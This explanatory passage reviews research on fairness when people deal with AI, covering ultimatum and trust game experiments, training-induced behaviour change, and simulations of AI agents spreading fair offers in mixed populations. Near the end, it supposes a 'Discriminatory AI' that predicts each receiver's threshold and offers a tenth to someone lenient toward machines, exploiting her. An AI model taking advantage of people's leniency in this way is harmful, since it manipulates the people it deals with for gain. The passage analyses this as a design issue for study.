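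Her alpha may not have changed. Rejecting an offer normally has no effect beyond that round, but rejecting one during training might make the AI's later offers more generous. If she expects to receive those offers herself, she is giving up money now to get more later, and if she expects other people to receive them, she may be doing it to help them. Anyone who estimates her alpha by assuming she cares only about the current round will mistake either motive for envy.

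The experiments do not show people's motives, because the researchers did not ask about them. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The behavior persisted after training, which fits such a tendency better than deliberate planning for the future. It also means that researchers could not get ordinary choices from the same people just by telling them that training was over.

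Whether this distortion matters depends on what the program is for. A program meant to predict which offers people will accept needs to be fitted to their ordinary choices. For a program meant to follow people's standards of fairness, the choices they made while training it may be more useful, since they may have been trying to show it how to behave. But they may also have wanted better offers, so a designer can't assume that these choices reveal a standard.

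A model's fairness also depends on whether the people in its training data were playing with humans or machines. A program that learned the second player's role in the trust game by copying how people treated humans would return a partner's cooperation 75 percent of the time. If it copied how people treated the AI, it would do so only 34 percent of the time, even when its partner was human.

### Human responses inside a simulation

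Researchers also simulate how AI agents might change fairness in a whole population. The results depend on how the simulated people respond to machines. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (2023) gives each simulated person one offer and one minimum acceptable offer, which change when people copy others who earn more. In earlier models of this kind, offers often fell toward zero.

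Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, used a similar approach with separate groups of proposers and receivers. Each group had 100 humans, and the researchers added AI agents to one or both. Proposers offered either half or a tenth of the money. Strict receivers accepted only offers of half, while lenient ones accepted either offer. The humans changed their strategies by copying others in their group, and the AI agents never changed theirs.

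AI receivers that insisted on half did much more to spread fairness than AI proposers that offered half. When people paid little attention to earnings in deciding whom to copy, one such receiver was enough to make both human groups fair. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, it took about 58 such receivers, and AI proposers alone had no effect.

Much of this depends on people copying an AI as readily as they copy a human. Once all proposers offer half, strict and lenient receivers earn the same amount, so people have no financial reason to become strict. If one of 100 lenient people becomes strict by chance, the probability that everyone eventually becomes strict is 1 percent. According to Song and colleagues' formula, adding one strict AI raises this to about 19 percent if people also copy the AI, but it would stay at 1 percent if they copied only other humans.

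In the simulation, each human receiver also holds people and machines to the same standard. *Money talks* shows that some people have two standards, since its participants rejected human and computer offers at different rates. This matters for what Song and colleagues call the Discriminatory AI, an agent that predicts what each receiver will accept and offers half only to those who insist on it. It spread fairness better than the other agents in the simulation because it rewarded strict receivers.

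Suppose someone insists on half from a person but would accept a tenth from a machine. If the Discriminatory AI correctly predicted her response to it, it would offer her a tenth. Her strictness with people wouldn't improve that offer, and the AI would be taking advantage of her leniency toward machines.

Proposers in the simulation also make the same offer to humans and machines. Suppose there are 100 strict AI receivers and 100 lenient human ones. A proposer who always offers half keeps 50% of the money on average, and one who always offers a tenth keeps 45%, because the AI receivers reject it. But a proposer who could tell them apart would keep 70% by offering half to the machines and a tenth to the people, so if proposers copy the most successful strategy, they would end up being fair only to machines.

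Modelers could test whether strict AI receivers still spread fairness by giving the simulated people separate offers and standards for humans and machines. They could start with the rejection rates from *Money talks* to set the standards, but they would also need evidence on whether people copy an AI's behavior at all.
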